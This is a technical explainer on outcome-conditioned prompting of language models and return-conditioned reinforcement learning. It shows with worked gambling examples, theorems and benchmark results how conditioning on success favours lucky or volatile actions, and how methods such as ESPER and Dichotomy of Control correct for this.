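# Outcome-conditioned prompting of language models and survivorship bias in training text

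## What it means to condition a language model on success

Outcome-conditioned prompting means stating in a prompt that the text to follow comes from an expert, succeeded, or met a test, in order to get better output from a language model. For example, a prompt might describe the writer as a leading cardiologist, introduce a business plan as the one that succeeded, or place a comment such as "The code below passes all its tests" above an empty function. The practice resembles return conditioning, a method from reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards). A known weakness of return conditioning is that it can favour actions that worked only by luck.

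Language models learn from written records, and people write about their successes more readily than their failures. Survivorship bias is the error of taking successes as typical when the failures are missing from the record. Anyone who studies business through the memoirs of rich founders is exposed to this bias, and a language model may be too if its prompt describes the outcome as a success.

### The prompt as evidence

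A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given the beginning of a document, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and repeated sampling from those probabilities produces a continuation. The model processes an instruction or a wish the same way as any other text. The words "this plan succeeded" change its output only because documents containing such words differ from documents without them in the training text.

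*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a good enough predictor of text contains some model of the world behind the text, including who was writing, what had happened to them, and how their words reached the internet. When a prompt fixes some of the words, the predictor's probabilities shift towards the states of the world most likely to have produced them, and the continuation follows from those states. Later events can be evidence about earlier ones. If someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very probably there yesterday. In the same way, news that a plan succeeded is evidence about what the plan contained. The paper presents this as a plausible but not established description of large language models.

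News of success is evidence about more than the quality of the plan. In one of their examples, a predictor is told that Evan Hubinger has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. Given little information about him, the most likely explanation is that he went home to his family. Given a lot of information, including that he grew up in the Bay, an earthquake becomes the better explanation, because even an excellent predictor could not have foreseen that kind of event. The same reasoning applies to the business plan. A brilliant plan would explain the word "succeeded", but so would an ordinary plan with good luck, and ordinary plans are far more common.

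Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the trade-off exact. In reinforcement learning a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the behaviour policy is the one that produced the recorded data. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, defines the success-conditioned policy as the distribution of actions found among recorded attempts that succeeded. For an action $a$ in a situation $s$,

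$$P(a \mid s, \text{success}) = \frac{P(a \mid s)\; P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every action, so actions differ only in the numerator, which is how often people take the action times how often it succeeds when they do. A common action that sometimes works can therefore outweigh a rare one that nearly always works. The formula also has no term for how much an action loses when it fails. For a language model, Russo takes the situation to be the text so far, the action to be the next token, and the behaviour policy to be the base model's ordinary predictions. The action can also be thought of as a whole strategy, which is usually what the person writing the prompt cares about.

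A prompt, however, supplies the claim of success and not the success. Hubinger and colleagues insist on the difference: one can condition a model only on observations, never on facts, and even a web address attached to a document is an observation that someone may have faked or mislabelled. The formula needs a small repair to take this in. Suppose writers claim success after a share $t$ of real successes and a share $f$ of failures, whatever action they took. Then the factor that multiplies the popularity of an action is no longer $P(\text{success} \mid s, a)$ but

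$$f + (t - f)\,P(\text{success} \mid s, a).$$

If writers never claim success falsely, $f$ is zero and the original rule applies. If they claim success as often after failures as after successes, the factor is the same for every action, so the claim doesn't change the actions' probabilities. The prompt therefore has a larger effect when writers report success more honestly, whether that effect is helpful or harmful.

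### Likelihood and optimality

The forum post *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* concludes that conditions placed on a generative model "sort outcomes based on likelihood, not optimality". For example, a powerful optimiser asked for a lot of paperclips might turn everything in reach into paperclips. A generative model given the same request returns the most likely story in which someone ends up with a lot of paperclips, which is that a person buys them from a shop. The post counts this as a safety advantage of generative models, since their output stays close to the world that the training text describes.

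The same property is a limitation for someone who wants the best plan available. Quality does affect the ranking, because the chance of success is one of the two factors in Bayes' rule, but it enters only once, and a large difference in popularity can outweigh it. Repeating the conditioning would change that. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) proves, for a broad class of decision problems, that repeated rounds of success conditioning, each starting from the improved policy of the previous round, converge on the best policy that uses only actions the original policy already took. A prompt amounts to a single round. Adding praise such as "brilliant" or "award-winning" doesn't add rounds, since it only changes which event the model is conditioned on.

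### Return conditioning

Reinforcement learning had a version of the success prompt, called return conditioning, before prompting became common. The return is the total reward collected over one attempt at a task. Ordinary methods either learn to predict the return of each action and choose the action with the highest prediction, or adjust the policy directly to raise returns. Return conditioning instead trains a model to predict actions from the situation and the return that followed, and then gives the model a high return as input to get the actions that go with it.

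*Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) presented the idea as a way to turn reinforcement learning into supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with the right answer attached. The agent receives a command such as "get so much reward within so much time". It learns what such commands mean by taking any two moments from its own history and acting as if it had been commanded to get the reward it actually collected between them. Every stretch of past behaviour, however clumsy, thus becomes a correct example of how to carry out some command.

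The companion paper put this into practice. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, define a behaviour function, which in its simplest form is a matter of counting:

$$B(a, s, d^r, d^h) = \frac{N^a(s, d^r, d^h)}{N(s, d^r, d^h)}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded stretches that start in situation $s$, last $d^h$ steps and collect a total reward of $d^r$, and $N^a$ is the number of those that began with action $a$. Because most combinations never occur in the data, a neural network replaces the table. Neither count includes stretches that began with the same action but collected a different total reward. Srivastava and colleagues also kept only the best attempts so far in the agent's memory, to push learning towards higher returns, although the agent might then no longer obey commands for low ones. In testing, they assumed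 that an agent could repeat the returns it had once obtained, which they accepted would not hold in arbitrarily random environments.

In the same months, Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) presented a closely related method in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*. They argue that a mediocre attempt is a perfect demonstration of how to get a mediocre result, so an agent can learn from every attempt. They also tried a second label, the advantage, which measures how much better an attempt went than expected from its starting situation. Agents trained with the advantage label did substantially better on all their benchmark tasks than agents trained with the raw return. Subtracting the expected result removes the luck of starting in a good position, but not any luck that came afterwards.

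*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) made the idea popular. Chen, Lu and colleagues trained a model with the architecture of GPT, OpenAI's language model, on sequences in which each step consists of the return still to come, the situation and the action. To use the model, they set the initial return to the value they wanted and, after each action, subtracted the reward just received. In their simplest illustration, they trained the model only on random walks on a graph, yet it produced shortest paths when they set the target return to the highest possible value. On a set of video games and simulated robots, the model matched or beat the leading methods for learning from fixed data. They described the return tokens as specifying the expertise of the policy, "acting as a prompt for generation".

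Moving through a graph involves no chance, so a path that worked once will work again. Most of the standard benchmarks are also deterministic, as Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) pointed out in *You Can't Count on Luck*, so good scores on them were little evidence of how return conditioning works when outcomes depend partly on chance. Schmidhuber had already seen this problem. For environments with randomness, he proposed either commands that name an expected reward, estimated by averaging, or a time stamp on each experience, so that a few lucky episodes would not mislead the learner.

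### How far the analogy goes

In both cases, a model learns to predict what people or agents did, and the user then conditions it on a good result. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) explicitly makes this connection. Its training data mix expert and non-expert play, so it defines an "expert" label whose probability rises exponentially with the future return. It uses that label to steer the model, much as others had steered text generators. *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) describes a method between the two, which fine-tunes a dialogue model on text with a special token for the reward of each response. When the reward is binary, training uses tokens for 0 and 1, and the user always asks for 1 when generating a response.

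Ordinary prompting is looser than this. Nobody attached a measured return to every document in a web corpus, and most documents don't state how things turned out. Where such a statement exists, a person wrote it for their own reasons and without a fixed scale, and it may be false. The reward tokens for dialogue, by contrast, came from a scoring procedure that also covered failures. Chen and colleagues noted another difference when they compared their method with controllable text generation, which is that a text label normally stays fixed while the target return goes down as rewards come in. The statement "this plan succeeded" in a prompt is likewise not updated partway through the plan.

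Numbers in a prompt can still affect a model's output even if the model was never trained to use them. *SeDT* (2026) added return-style scores to the turns of a conversation, gave the result to chat models without such training, and reported gains for models from three developers. It attributes the gains to pretraining text being full of outlines, agendas and code comments that mark what is important, but this is a guess. The scores also marked how much weight a turn should carry, not how an attempt ended, so the result only weakly supports the analogy.

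### Traits, single outcomes and records

The three prompts at the start differ in how much luck can affect what they describe. A trait label describes a lasting property of the author or source, such as "a leading cardiologist", a chess rating or a web address. An outcome label describes how one attempt ended, as in "this plan succeeded" or "this code passes all tests". An extreme-outcome label describes one attempt that ended exceptionally well, as in "the trade that made a record profit".

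A trait describes an author across many attempts. Someone with a high chess rating has won some games by playing well and others because an opponent blundered, and has lost some through their own blunders. If the luck in each game is independent, its effect on the player's average result shrinks with the square root of the number of games, while the effect of skill remains. Conditioning on the trait therefore means predicting what such a person would do, including their failures. A single outcome reflects both skill and luck, and its label doesn't show how much each contributed.

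Paster and colleagues proved that a model of this kind, with unlimited data, can reliably deliver the result it is asked for exactly when knowing the result would give no extra information about how the environment responded to the agent's actions. A win in a dice game fails this condition because knowing that the player won gives some information about the rolls. The researchers propose sorting recorded attempts into clusters so that knowing an attempt's cluster doesn't help predict the chance events, then labeling each attempt with its cluster's average return. They suggest thinking of each cluster as the data from a distinct policy, which is very close to sorting documents by author.

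A label worded as a trait can still describe an outcome. "A legendary investor" sounds like a trait, but if the investor's reputation rests on one enormous bet, the label reflects luck about as much as a report of the bet would. The "expert" label in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* is also an outcome label, because it is defined in terms of the return.

Chance most affects labels that name extreme outcomes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that when outcomes depend partly on chance, conditioning on a high return selects actions with a high upper tail instead of a high average. Cautious actions seldom produce record results, good or bad, so record results come disproportionately from volatile actions. If the prompt names a result beyond any in the data, training no longer constrains the answer.

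### The worry in steps

The case against outcome-conditioned prompts is a chain, and different evidence bears on each link.

1. The output of a language model is a prediction from its training corpus. For a base model this is close to a definition. A chat model, which is a base model with further training to follow instructions and usually to earn reward, may respond to an expert role as to an order, and experiments with source labels and expert personas test how much of the older behaviour is left.

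2. A claim of success in the prompt shifts the prediction as evidence of a real success would. Code and chess are the places to check this, because a machine can grade the program or the move and see whether the claim changed anything.

3. Outcomes depend partly on luck. How far this is true varies a great deal by subject. A program that passes a fixed set of tests will normally pass them again, while a plan that succeeded in one year's market may fail in the next. A gambling task from reinforcement learning isolates the effect of chance, and Russo's theorems set limits on the damage it can do.

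4. Written records contain a larger share of wins than life does. It isn't obvious that this makes matters worse, given that a user who asks for a win has already set the losses aside; Paster and colleagues found that the failures of an action drop out of view even when the record is complete. A calculation about selective reporting shows when the missing losses do further harm.

5. The model therefore imitates strategies that owed their success to luck. Language models that bet and invest provide the most direct test, since in those settings a strategy can win often and still lose money on average.

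## A gambling task on which return conditioning picks lucky actions

Paster and colleagues built a small example of the fault, with one decision and three actions. The large gamble wins 5 half the time and loses 15 otherwise, for an average of −5. The small gamble wins 1 or loses 6 with equal chances, for an average of −2.5. The safe action always pays 1. The recorded players chose among the three at random, so the behaviour policy averages about −2.17 per play. A player who knew the payoffs would choose the safe action, since it always pays as much as the small gamble does when it wins, and the large gamble loses 5 on average.

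### What each target return produces

Suppose a user asks for a return of 1. Out of every six recorded plays, about two are safe and both of them return 1. Another two are small gambles, and one of those returns 1. The large gamble never does. The plays that returned 1 therefore contain one small gamble for every two safe actions, and a model trained on return-labelled plays reproduces that mixture:

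$$P(\text{small gamble} \mid \text{return} = 1) = \frac{\tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac12}{\tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 \cdot 1} = \frac13.$$

The average return is then $\tfrac13(-2.5) + \tfrac23(1) \approx -0.17$, which is two points better than the recorded players' average. It is still a loss, even though the user could have had the return of 1 they asked for on every play.

A user who asks for 5, the highest return in the data, does much worse. Only the large gamble ever paid 5, so the model chooses it every time and averages −5, more than twice the average loss from choosing at random. Asking for −15, the lowest return, produces the same behaviour, because only the large gamble ever lost that much.

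| Policy | Actions chosen | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Target return of 5 | large gamble | −5.00 |
| Target return of 1 | one third small gamble, two thirds safe | −0.17 |
| Target return of −6 | small gamble | −2.50 |
| Target return of −15 | large gamble | −5.00 |
| Random behaviour policy | one third each | −2.17 |
| Best policy | safe action | 1.00 |

Prompts seldom name an exact return. A prompt such as "this bet made money" covers any positive return, and the same arithmetic applies. Of the plays that made money, half were safe actions, a quarter were small gambles and a quarter were large gambles. A player who chooses actions in those proportions averages about −1.38 per play. The chance of making money rises from two thirds to three quarters, consistent with Russo's proof that conditioning on success never lowers the success rate. The player still loses money on average because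 the success rate counts each play equally, whether it wins 1 or loses 15.

Bayes' rule has no term for the size of a loss, so if the small gamble lost 600 instead of 6, a target of 1 would still produce it a third of the time, for an average loss of about 99 per play. The probabilities do depend on how often the recorded players chose each action. If they had taken the small gamble 80% of the time and each of the other actions 10%, a target of 1 would produce the small gamble 80% of the time, for an average of −1.8. Paster and colleagues note that the resulting actions can be arbitrarily bad, depending on how people collected the data and how the environment behaves.

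### Which goals a model can reliably reach

Return conditioning goes wrong here because the selected plays don't match the real game. Among the plays that returned 1, the small gamble wins every time. No policy could achieve this, because the machine pays out only half the time. A model that copies the choices in those plays will still win the small gamble only half the time.

The theorem of Paster and colleagues turns this into an exact condition. Let $\tau$ stand for a whole attempt, with its situations $s_0, s_1, \dots$ and actions $a_0, a_1, \dots$, and let $I(\tau)$ be whatever fact about the attempt serves as its label, such as the total return. A goal $z$ is one value of that label. They call a goal consistently achievable if a policy with $z$ as its target ends up with $I(\tau) = z$ every time. Suppose that the model has learned the recorded action probabilities perfectly and that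 some recorded attempts did reach $z$. Then $z$ is consistently achievable if and only if, at every step,

$$p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, I(\tau) = z).$$

The left side is the probability, in the recorded data, of the next situation given everything so far. The right side is the same probability, but also given that the attempt went on to reach the goal. The two are equal when knowing that the attempt succeeded doesn't help predict the environment's random changes.

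The reason is easiest to see by splitting the probability of an attempt into the agent's part and the environment's part:

$$p(\tau \mid z) = \prod_t p(a_t \mid \text{past}, z) \; \prod_t p(s_{t+1} \mid \text{past}, a_t, z).$$

When the trained model acts, it reproduces the first product. The environment supplies the second, but without $z$, because the real slot machine doesn't depend on the target. If leaving out $z$ changes nothing, the new attempts follow the same distribution as the recorded attempts that reached the goal, so they reach it too. Otherwise, some of the new attempts will miss.

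In the gambling task, a player who takes the small gamble has a 50% chance of winning. Once we know the play returned 1, that chance becomes 100%, so a return of 1 fails the test. The label "took the small gamble" passes because it gives no information about whether the machine paid. In a deterministic environment, every label passes because the next situation is already certain. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfect model, so a larger network or a longer record can't fix a goal that fails the test.

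### Replacing the result with an average

Paster and colleagues propose a fix that follows from the theorem, which is to label each attempt with the average return of its cluster. In the gambling task, the natural clusters are the three actions, whose average returns are −5, −2.5 and 1. A request for a return of 1 now leads only to the safe action. No attempt is labelled 5 any more, because no action earns 5 on average.

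Sorting is easy with three actions and hard in a long game, so their method, ESPER (short for "environment-stochasticity-independent representations"), learns the clusters with neural networks. One network assigns each attempt to a cluster $I$. A second one tries to forecast the environment's next move, with the cluster as a possible clue. The researchers train the first network to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\beta_{\text{act}} \log p(a_t \mid s_t, I) + \beta_{\text{adv}} \log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t, I)\right],$$

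where the two $\beta$s are weights. The first term rewards clusters that help to predict the agent's actions. The second penalises clusters that help to predict the environment. Without the first term the network could put every attempt into one cluster, which would leak no luck and be of no use. Once the clusters are in place, a further network estimates the average return of each, and an ordinary return-conditioned model trains on those averages in place of the raw returns.

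Chess ratings, as averages over many games, come close to being ready-made labels of this kind.

### Three games with chance in them

Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with Decision Transformer on three tasks, using the same model and training code and changing only the label. They also tested Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a standard method that learns a cautious estimate of the return from each action and picks the action with the highest one.

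For the gambling task, they recorded 100,000 steps of random play. For Connect Four, in which players drop pieces into columns and try to line up four, they recorded a million steps against an opponent that has a 20% chance of not playing in the rightmost column. Some of the data came from a player that always uses that column and so relies on this weakness. The rest came from a player that mostly makes the move it rates best but sometimes moves at random. The third task was a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle in which the player slides numbered tiles together to make larger ones. The player gets a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile and nothing otherwise. They recorded five million steps from a mixture of random play and a trained expert.

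The scores below are averages over three training runs, each at the target return that worked best. The highest possible average is 1 on every task.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The gambling score of −0.02 is consistent with the predicted −0.17, since the three runs had a standard deviation of 0.24. Reporting the best target also makes return conditioning look better than it would in use. The researchers could test many targets in the game and keep the best one, whereas a user who asked for the highest recorded return would have got about −5. Missing failures did not cause the poor result, since the record included the losing plays.

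Paster and colleagues report two conflicting Connect Four scores for Decision Transformer. They list 0.80 in their table of best scores, but they write in the text that the agent can't exceed an average return of 0.2, which they equate with winning 60% of its games. That conversion is correct if there are no draws, since a win scores 1 and a loss −1. On the same scale, 0.80 would mean winning 90% of games. Reading 0.80 as a win rate doesn't resolve the conflict, because it would correspond to a return of 0.6. Both numbers are meant to be the best average return the agent achieved, so they can't both be right for the same set of runs. ESPER comes out ahead in either case, but whether Decision Transformer did better or worse than CQL depends on which number is right.

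In their summary of the work, Paster and colleagues report that the return-conditioned agent in Connect Four sometimes wrongly assumes that the opponent will make its mistake. This is the same error as in the small gambling task, but in a longer game. Stacking pieces in the rightmost column wins when the opponent lapses, and the recorded wins include many such lapses.

In the game 2048, Decision Transformer won about 60% of the time at best. Its win rate stayed flat as the data grew from 5% of the five million frames to all of them, while ESPER came closer to its targets. A larger sample gives a more accurate estimate of which actions preceded wins, but that is the wrong quantity to estimate. The experiment covers only one game and a twentyfold range of data, but the theorem gives a reason to expect the same result elsewhere.

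With ESPER, the researchers could set the win rate in 2048 anywhere from about 30% to about 80%. The ends of that range match the win rates of the random player and the expert who produced the data, so the clusters had more or less identified who was playing. ESPER separated the expert's games from the random player's lucky ones, which the win label alone could not do, but it didn't find a better way to play than the expert's.

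A further check on the gambling task supports the explanation. Paster and colleagues trained several versions of ESPER with different settings and measured how much the clusters helped predict what the environment would do. The versions whose clusters leaked information about luck performed worse. They acknowledge that ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, that its adversarial training can be sensitive to settings, and that the same set of attempts can be clustered in many ways, some of which work better than others.

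### How much luck is too much

A goal can fail the theorem's test by a wide margin or a tiny one, and in practice the difference matters. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, put a limit on the shortfall. Suppose an attempt lasts $H$ steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest chance that a step departs from its usual result, and let $\alpha$ be the share of recorded attempts that achieved the target return. If the target goes down by each reward as it comes in, as it does in Decision Transformer, then

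$$\text{target} - \text{average return achieved} \;\le\; \varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

If nothing after the start is random, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the model achieves the return the user asks for. If that return is also the best achievable and appears in the data, the model plays optimally. The guarantee weakens as $\varepsilon/\alpha$ grows, that is, as the target becomes so rare that unlikely random events could account for most of the attempts that reached it.

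An example from the same paper shows how little randomness is enough to make return conditioning fail. One action always gives a reward of 0.99. The other gives 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0. (The general version uses $1 - \varepsilon$ for 0.99 and $\varepsilon$ for 0.01.) The recorded players chose each action half the time. Only the second action ever gave 1, so a target of 1 makes the model choose it every time, for an average reward of 0.01. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.005$, the limit on the shortfall is about 2, which guarantees nothing because the total reward is at most 1.

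A user could avoid this by asking for 0.99 instead of 1. In another of their examples, no choice of target helps. A good arm of a slot machine pays 1 nine times in ten and a poor arm pays 1 once in ten, but the recorded players pulled the good arm only a tenth of the time. Wins come equally often from both arms ($0.1 \times 0.9$ against $0.9 \times 0.1$), so a model asked for a win pulls each arm half the time. It averages 0.5, compared with 0.18 for the recorded players and 0.9 for always pulling the good arm. The only possible returns are 0 and 1, so the user cannot ask for a smaller win. Labels such as "the plan succeeded" also have only one value for success and one for failure.

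Brandfonbrener and colleagues also show that return conditioning can fail in a game with no randomness in the environment. The first move leads to one of two branches. In the better branch, each right move earns 1, but the recorded players made the right move only a tenth of the time. In the worse branch, each right move earns 0.5, and they made it half the time. A total of $k$ therefore appears in proportion to $0.1^k$ in the better branch and $0.25^k$ in the worse one, so conditioning on any moderate total favors the worse branch. In a game of $H$ steps, totals above $H/2$ are possible only in the better branch, and seeing one takes around $10^{H/2}$ recorded games, or ten billion when $H$ is 20. A method that learns the value of each move separately avoids the problem because it can work out what a long run of right moves would earn without having seen one.

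This second fault appeared on standard benchmarks whose environments are not random. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that methods that learn the value of each move did better than return conditioning on most datasets, especially on mazes where the agent had to combine pieces of different recorded routes. Return conditioning did better when the data were few and already good. Decision Transformer outperformed the value-based methods on one task with only 25 human demonstrations, although those methods recovered on a version with 5,000 expert attempts. The researchers conclude that return conditioning is an excellent practical choice where its conditions hold, but is unlikely to be a general solution.

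### Choosing a way of behaving

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, agree with Paster and colleagues about the problem but object to parts of their solution, ESPER. ESPER removes information about random changes of situation but doesn't account for random rewards. It also gives the model an average return as the target, which mixes together different ways of playing that earn the same average. For example, a driver who passes an obstacle on the left and one who passes it on the right may do equally well, but blending the two would be undesirable.

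Their method keeps a separate code $z$ for the way the agent behaved, and requires that the code carry no information about the environment's luck:

$$\mathrm{MI}(r_t; z \mid \text{past}, s_t, a_t) = 0, \qquad \mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1}; z \mid \text{past}, s_t, a_t) = 0.$$

Mutual information (MI) measures how much knowing one quantity helps predict another. The first condition covers the reward $r_t$ and the second covers the next situation. The code may still contain any information about the agent's own future actions.

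The method also changes how the model is used. The program draws many codes, estimates the average return for each, and acts on the code with the highest estimate, so nobody has to name a target return. Yang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two actions, one that pays 100 with a probability of 1% and one that always pays 10. A target of 100 selects the first action, even though it averages only 1, while comparing averages selects the second. They prove that the estimated average for a code equals the average return the agent will actually get, provided that the learning is free of error and the probabilities in the recorded data match those in the world.

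The first test of Dichotomy of Control used the two-armed slot machine, with 1,000 recorded pulls and several degrees of imbalance between the arms. Return conditioning showed no preference for either arm, as the arithmetic predicts, while Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible average each time. The second test used FrozenLake, a game in which the agent crosses ice and sometimes slips sideways. The data were 100 attempts by a fairly competent player, with varying amounts of random action mixed in. When 30% of the actions were random, Decision Transformer and Dichotomy of Control did about equally well. At 50%, Dichotomy of Control was ahead at every level of slipperiness, and at 70%, Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain imitation of the data. The correction for luck thus mattered most when the recorded play was poor, since selecting a good player's wins brings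 in fewer flukes.

On simulated robots with added noise, Dichotomy of Control generally did better than Decision Transformer, with larger gains on harder tasks such as controlling a humanoid. A comparison method that limits all information about the future, without separating the agent's actions from luck, also generally did better than Decision Transformer, but its results depended heavily on one setting. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't combine the good parts of different attempts, which is what made the mazes difficult.

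Both repairs also rely on the environment behaving as it did in the training data. An agent's average return against one set of opponents may poorly predict its return against opponents who play to exploit it. For such adversarial settings, *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* treats training on expected returns (the approach of ESPER and Dichotomy of Control) as naive in the same way as training on observed returns.

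## When imitating successes helps and when it rewards volatility

Russo proved that conditioning on success never lowers the success rate. This holds even in the gambling task, where conditioning on a target of 5 gave a worse average return than choosing at random. The theorem applies when the goal is to succeed as often as possible, but the gambler's goal was a high average return, and it conditioned on reaching the target instead.

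### How much one round of imitation gains

Russo gives an example in which imitation barely improves the success rate. One arm of a slot machine wins 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%. The recorded players pull each arm equally often, so they win half their games. Of those wins, 50.5% came from the better arm, so a program that imitates the wins pulls that arm 50.5% of the time. The program wins 50.005% of its games, compared with the players' 50%. Always pulling the better arm would win 50.5%, so imitation achieves 1% of the possible gain.

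A short calculation gives the size of the gain for any single decision. Let $\pi_0(a)$ be the probability that the recorded players take action $a$, $Q(a)$ the chance of success after it, and $V$ their overall success rate. By Bayes' rule, the imitator takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_0(a)\,Q(a)/V$. Its success rate is then

$$\sum_a \frac{\pi_0(a)\,Q(a)}{V}\,Q(a) \;=\; \frac{V^2 + \mathrm{Var}(Q)}{V} \;=\; V\left(1 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{V^2}\right).$$

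The variance measures how much the chance of success differs between the actions that the players actually take. Since a variance is never negative, the success rate can't fall. Russo calls the last fraction the action-influence:

$$\mathcal{I} = \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } Q}{\text{average of } Q}\right)^2.$$

For the two arms, the standard deviation is 0.005 and the average is 0.5, so the influence is 0.0001. Multiplying this by the original success rate of 0.5 gives a gain of 0.00005.

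If the arms win 10% and 90% of the time, the influence is 0.64 and imitation raises the success rate from 50% to 82%. The gain depends on the spread between the arms relative to their average success rate, so small differences matter more when success is rare. Arms that win 1% and 3% of the time are only two percentage points apart, but imitation still raises the success rate from 2% to 2.5%, half of the possible gain. If the recorded players always make the same choice, the influence is zero and there is nothing to learn from their wins.

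The result extends to tasks with many decisions. From any situation $s$, the chance of success rises by at least the fraction $\mathcal{I}(s)$. The exact total gain is

$$\sum_s d_{\pi_+}(s)\; V_{\pi_0}(s)\; \mathcal{I}(s),$$

where $d_{\pi_+}(s)$ is the expected number of times the imitator reaches situation $s$, and $V_{\pi_0}(s)$ is the recorded players' chance of success from there. In a language model's output, a single token seldom changes whether a plan works, but the small influences add up over the length of the plan.

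### Why rare actions stay rare

Russo also shows that the success-conditioned policy is the solution to an optimisation problem. Among all policies within a certain distance of the recorded one, it has the largest gain by a standard estimate, which assumes that the new policy reaches the same situations as the old one. For a single situation, the distance is the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \frac{\left(\pi(a) - \pi_0(a)\right)^2}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

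Dividing by $\pi_0(a)$ makes the distance large when probability moves onto an action that the players rarely took. Common reinforcement learning methods also limit how far a policy may move, but they usually measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and the engineer sets the limit. In success conditioning, the limit is the influence, averaged over the situations in successful attempts.

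The choice of measure matters most for rare actions. Suppose the players took an action with a small probability $\delta$. As $\delta$ shrinks, the highest probability a new policy can give that action falls like $\sqrt{\delta}$ under a fixed chi-squared limit, but only like $1/\log(1/\delta)$ under a fixed limit on one form of the KL divergence. If one player in ten thousand takes the action, these expressions are about 0.01 and 0.11, ignoring constant factors.

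Bayes' rule also limits how much conditioning on success can raise an action's probability. No action can succeed more than 100% of the time, so conditioning can't multiply its probability by more than $1/V$. If half of all plans succeed, an idea found in one plan in a thousand reaches at most two in a thousand, even if it never fails. So when success is common, the words "this plan succeeded" do little to bring out an insight that few writers have had. If only one plan in a hundred counts as a success, the same idea could become up to a hundred times as likely. This is one reason to ask for a triumph instead of a success, though a triumph may depend more on luck.

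### When the label differs from the aim

Most tasks have more than two outcomes. Russo shows how to turn a graded return into a yes-or-no label without changing the aim. The method rescales the return to between 0 and 1, then labels each attempt a success with a probability equal to its rescaled return. An attempt with a rescaled return of 0.8 has an 80% chance of counting as a success. The expected success rate then equals the expected rescaled return, so the guarantee applies to both.

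In the gambling task, this label gives average scores of 0.5 for the large gamble, 0.625 for the small gamble and 0.8 for the safe action. Imitating the successes raises the average return modestly, from −2.17 to −1.69, as the theory predicts when actions' scores are fairly close together. The label "returned 5" doesn't track the average return in this way.

Russo calls any such substitute a proxy. For a given situation, the formula below compares the gain from conditioning on the proxy with the gain from conditioning on the true label. Both gains are in terms of the true aim, on the assumption that the recorded players make every decision after this one.

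$$\frac{\text{gain from the proxy}}{\text{gain from the true label}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tilde{\mathcal{I}}}{\mathcal{I}}} \;\times\; \mathrm{Corr}(Q, \tilde{Q})$$

Here $\tilde{Q}(a)$ is the chance that action $a$ earns the proxy label, and $\tilde{\mathcal{I}}$ is the influence calculated from those chances. The correlation, which Russo calls alignment, is calculated across the actions, with each action weighted by how often the recorded players took it. A proxy helps if it separates the actions more sharply than the true label does and still ranks them in roughly the right order.

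The gambling task contains both good and bad proxies. The true label has an influence of 0.037. The label "returned 1" has an influence of 0.67 and an alignment of 0.995, so it gains about 4.2 times as much as the true label, which accounts for the average of −0.17. The label "returned 5" has a higher influence, 2, because only one action can return 5. But that action is the worst of the three, so the label's alignment is −0.81 and the formula gives about −6.0, a loss six times the size of the true label's gain.

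### Raising the bar

Russo's second example has 100 arms, and the recorded players choose among them at random. Ninety-nine are moderate arms, whose rewards average 0.5 but usually fall near 0 or near 1. The other is a special arm, whose rewards average 0.9 and stay close to that value. The proxy counts an attempt as a success if its reward exceeds a threshold.

Russo finds that raising the threshold first increases the gain well beyond that of the true label and then turns it into a loss. The figures below reproduce the pattern with one simplification, which is that all the moderate arms have the same middle shape, whereas Russo varies it. (In the notation of the beta distribution, they are Beta(0.5, 0.5) and the special arm is Beta(18, 2).)

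| Condition | Special arm succeeds | Moderate arm succeeds | Special arm chosen | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | – | – | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| True label | 90% | 50% | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Reward above 0.80 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Reward above 0.97 | 11% | 11% | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Reward above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% | 0.501 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the special arm nearly always succeeds and the moderate arms usually fail. At 0.99, the special arm is too steady to succeed often, while each moderate arm, being more volatile, still has about a 6% chance. Even at 0.80, the imitator chooses the special arm only 3% of the time, because it is one arm among a hundred and a single round of imitation can raise its share only by a limited amount. The loss at 0.99 is slight only because the moderate arms are close to the overall average. If they had been much worse than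 average, the same selection would have caused a large loss.

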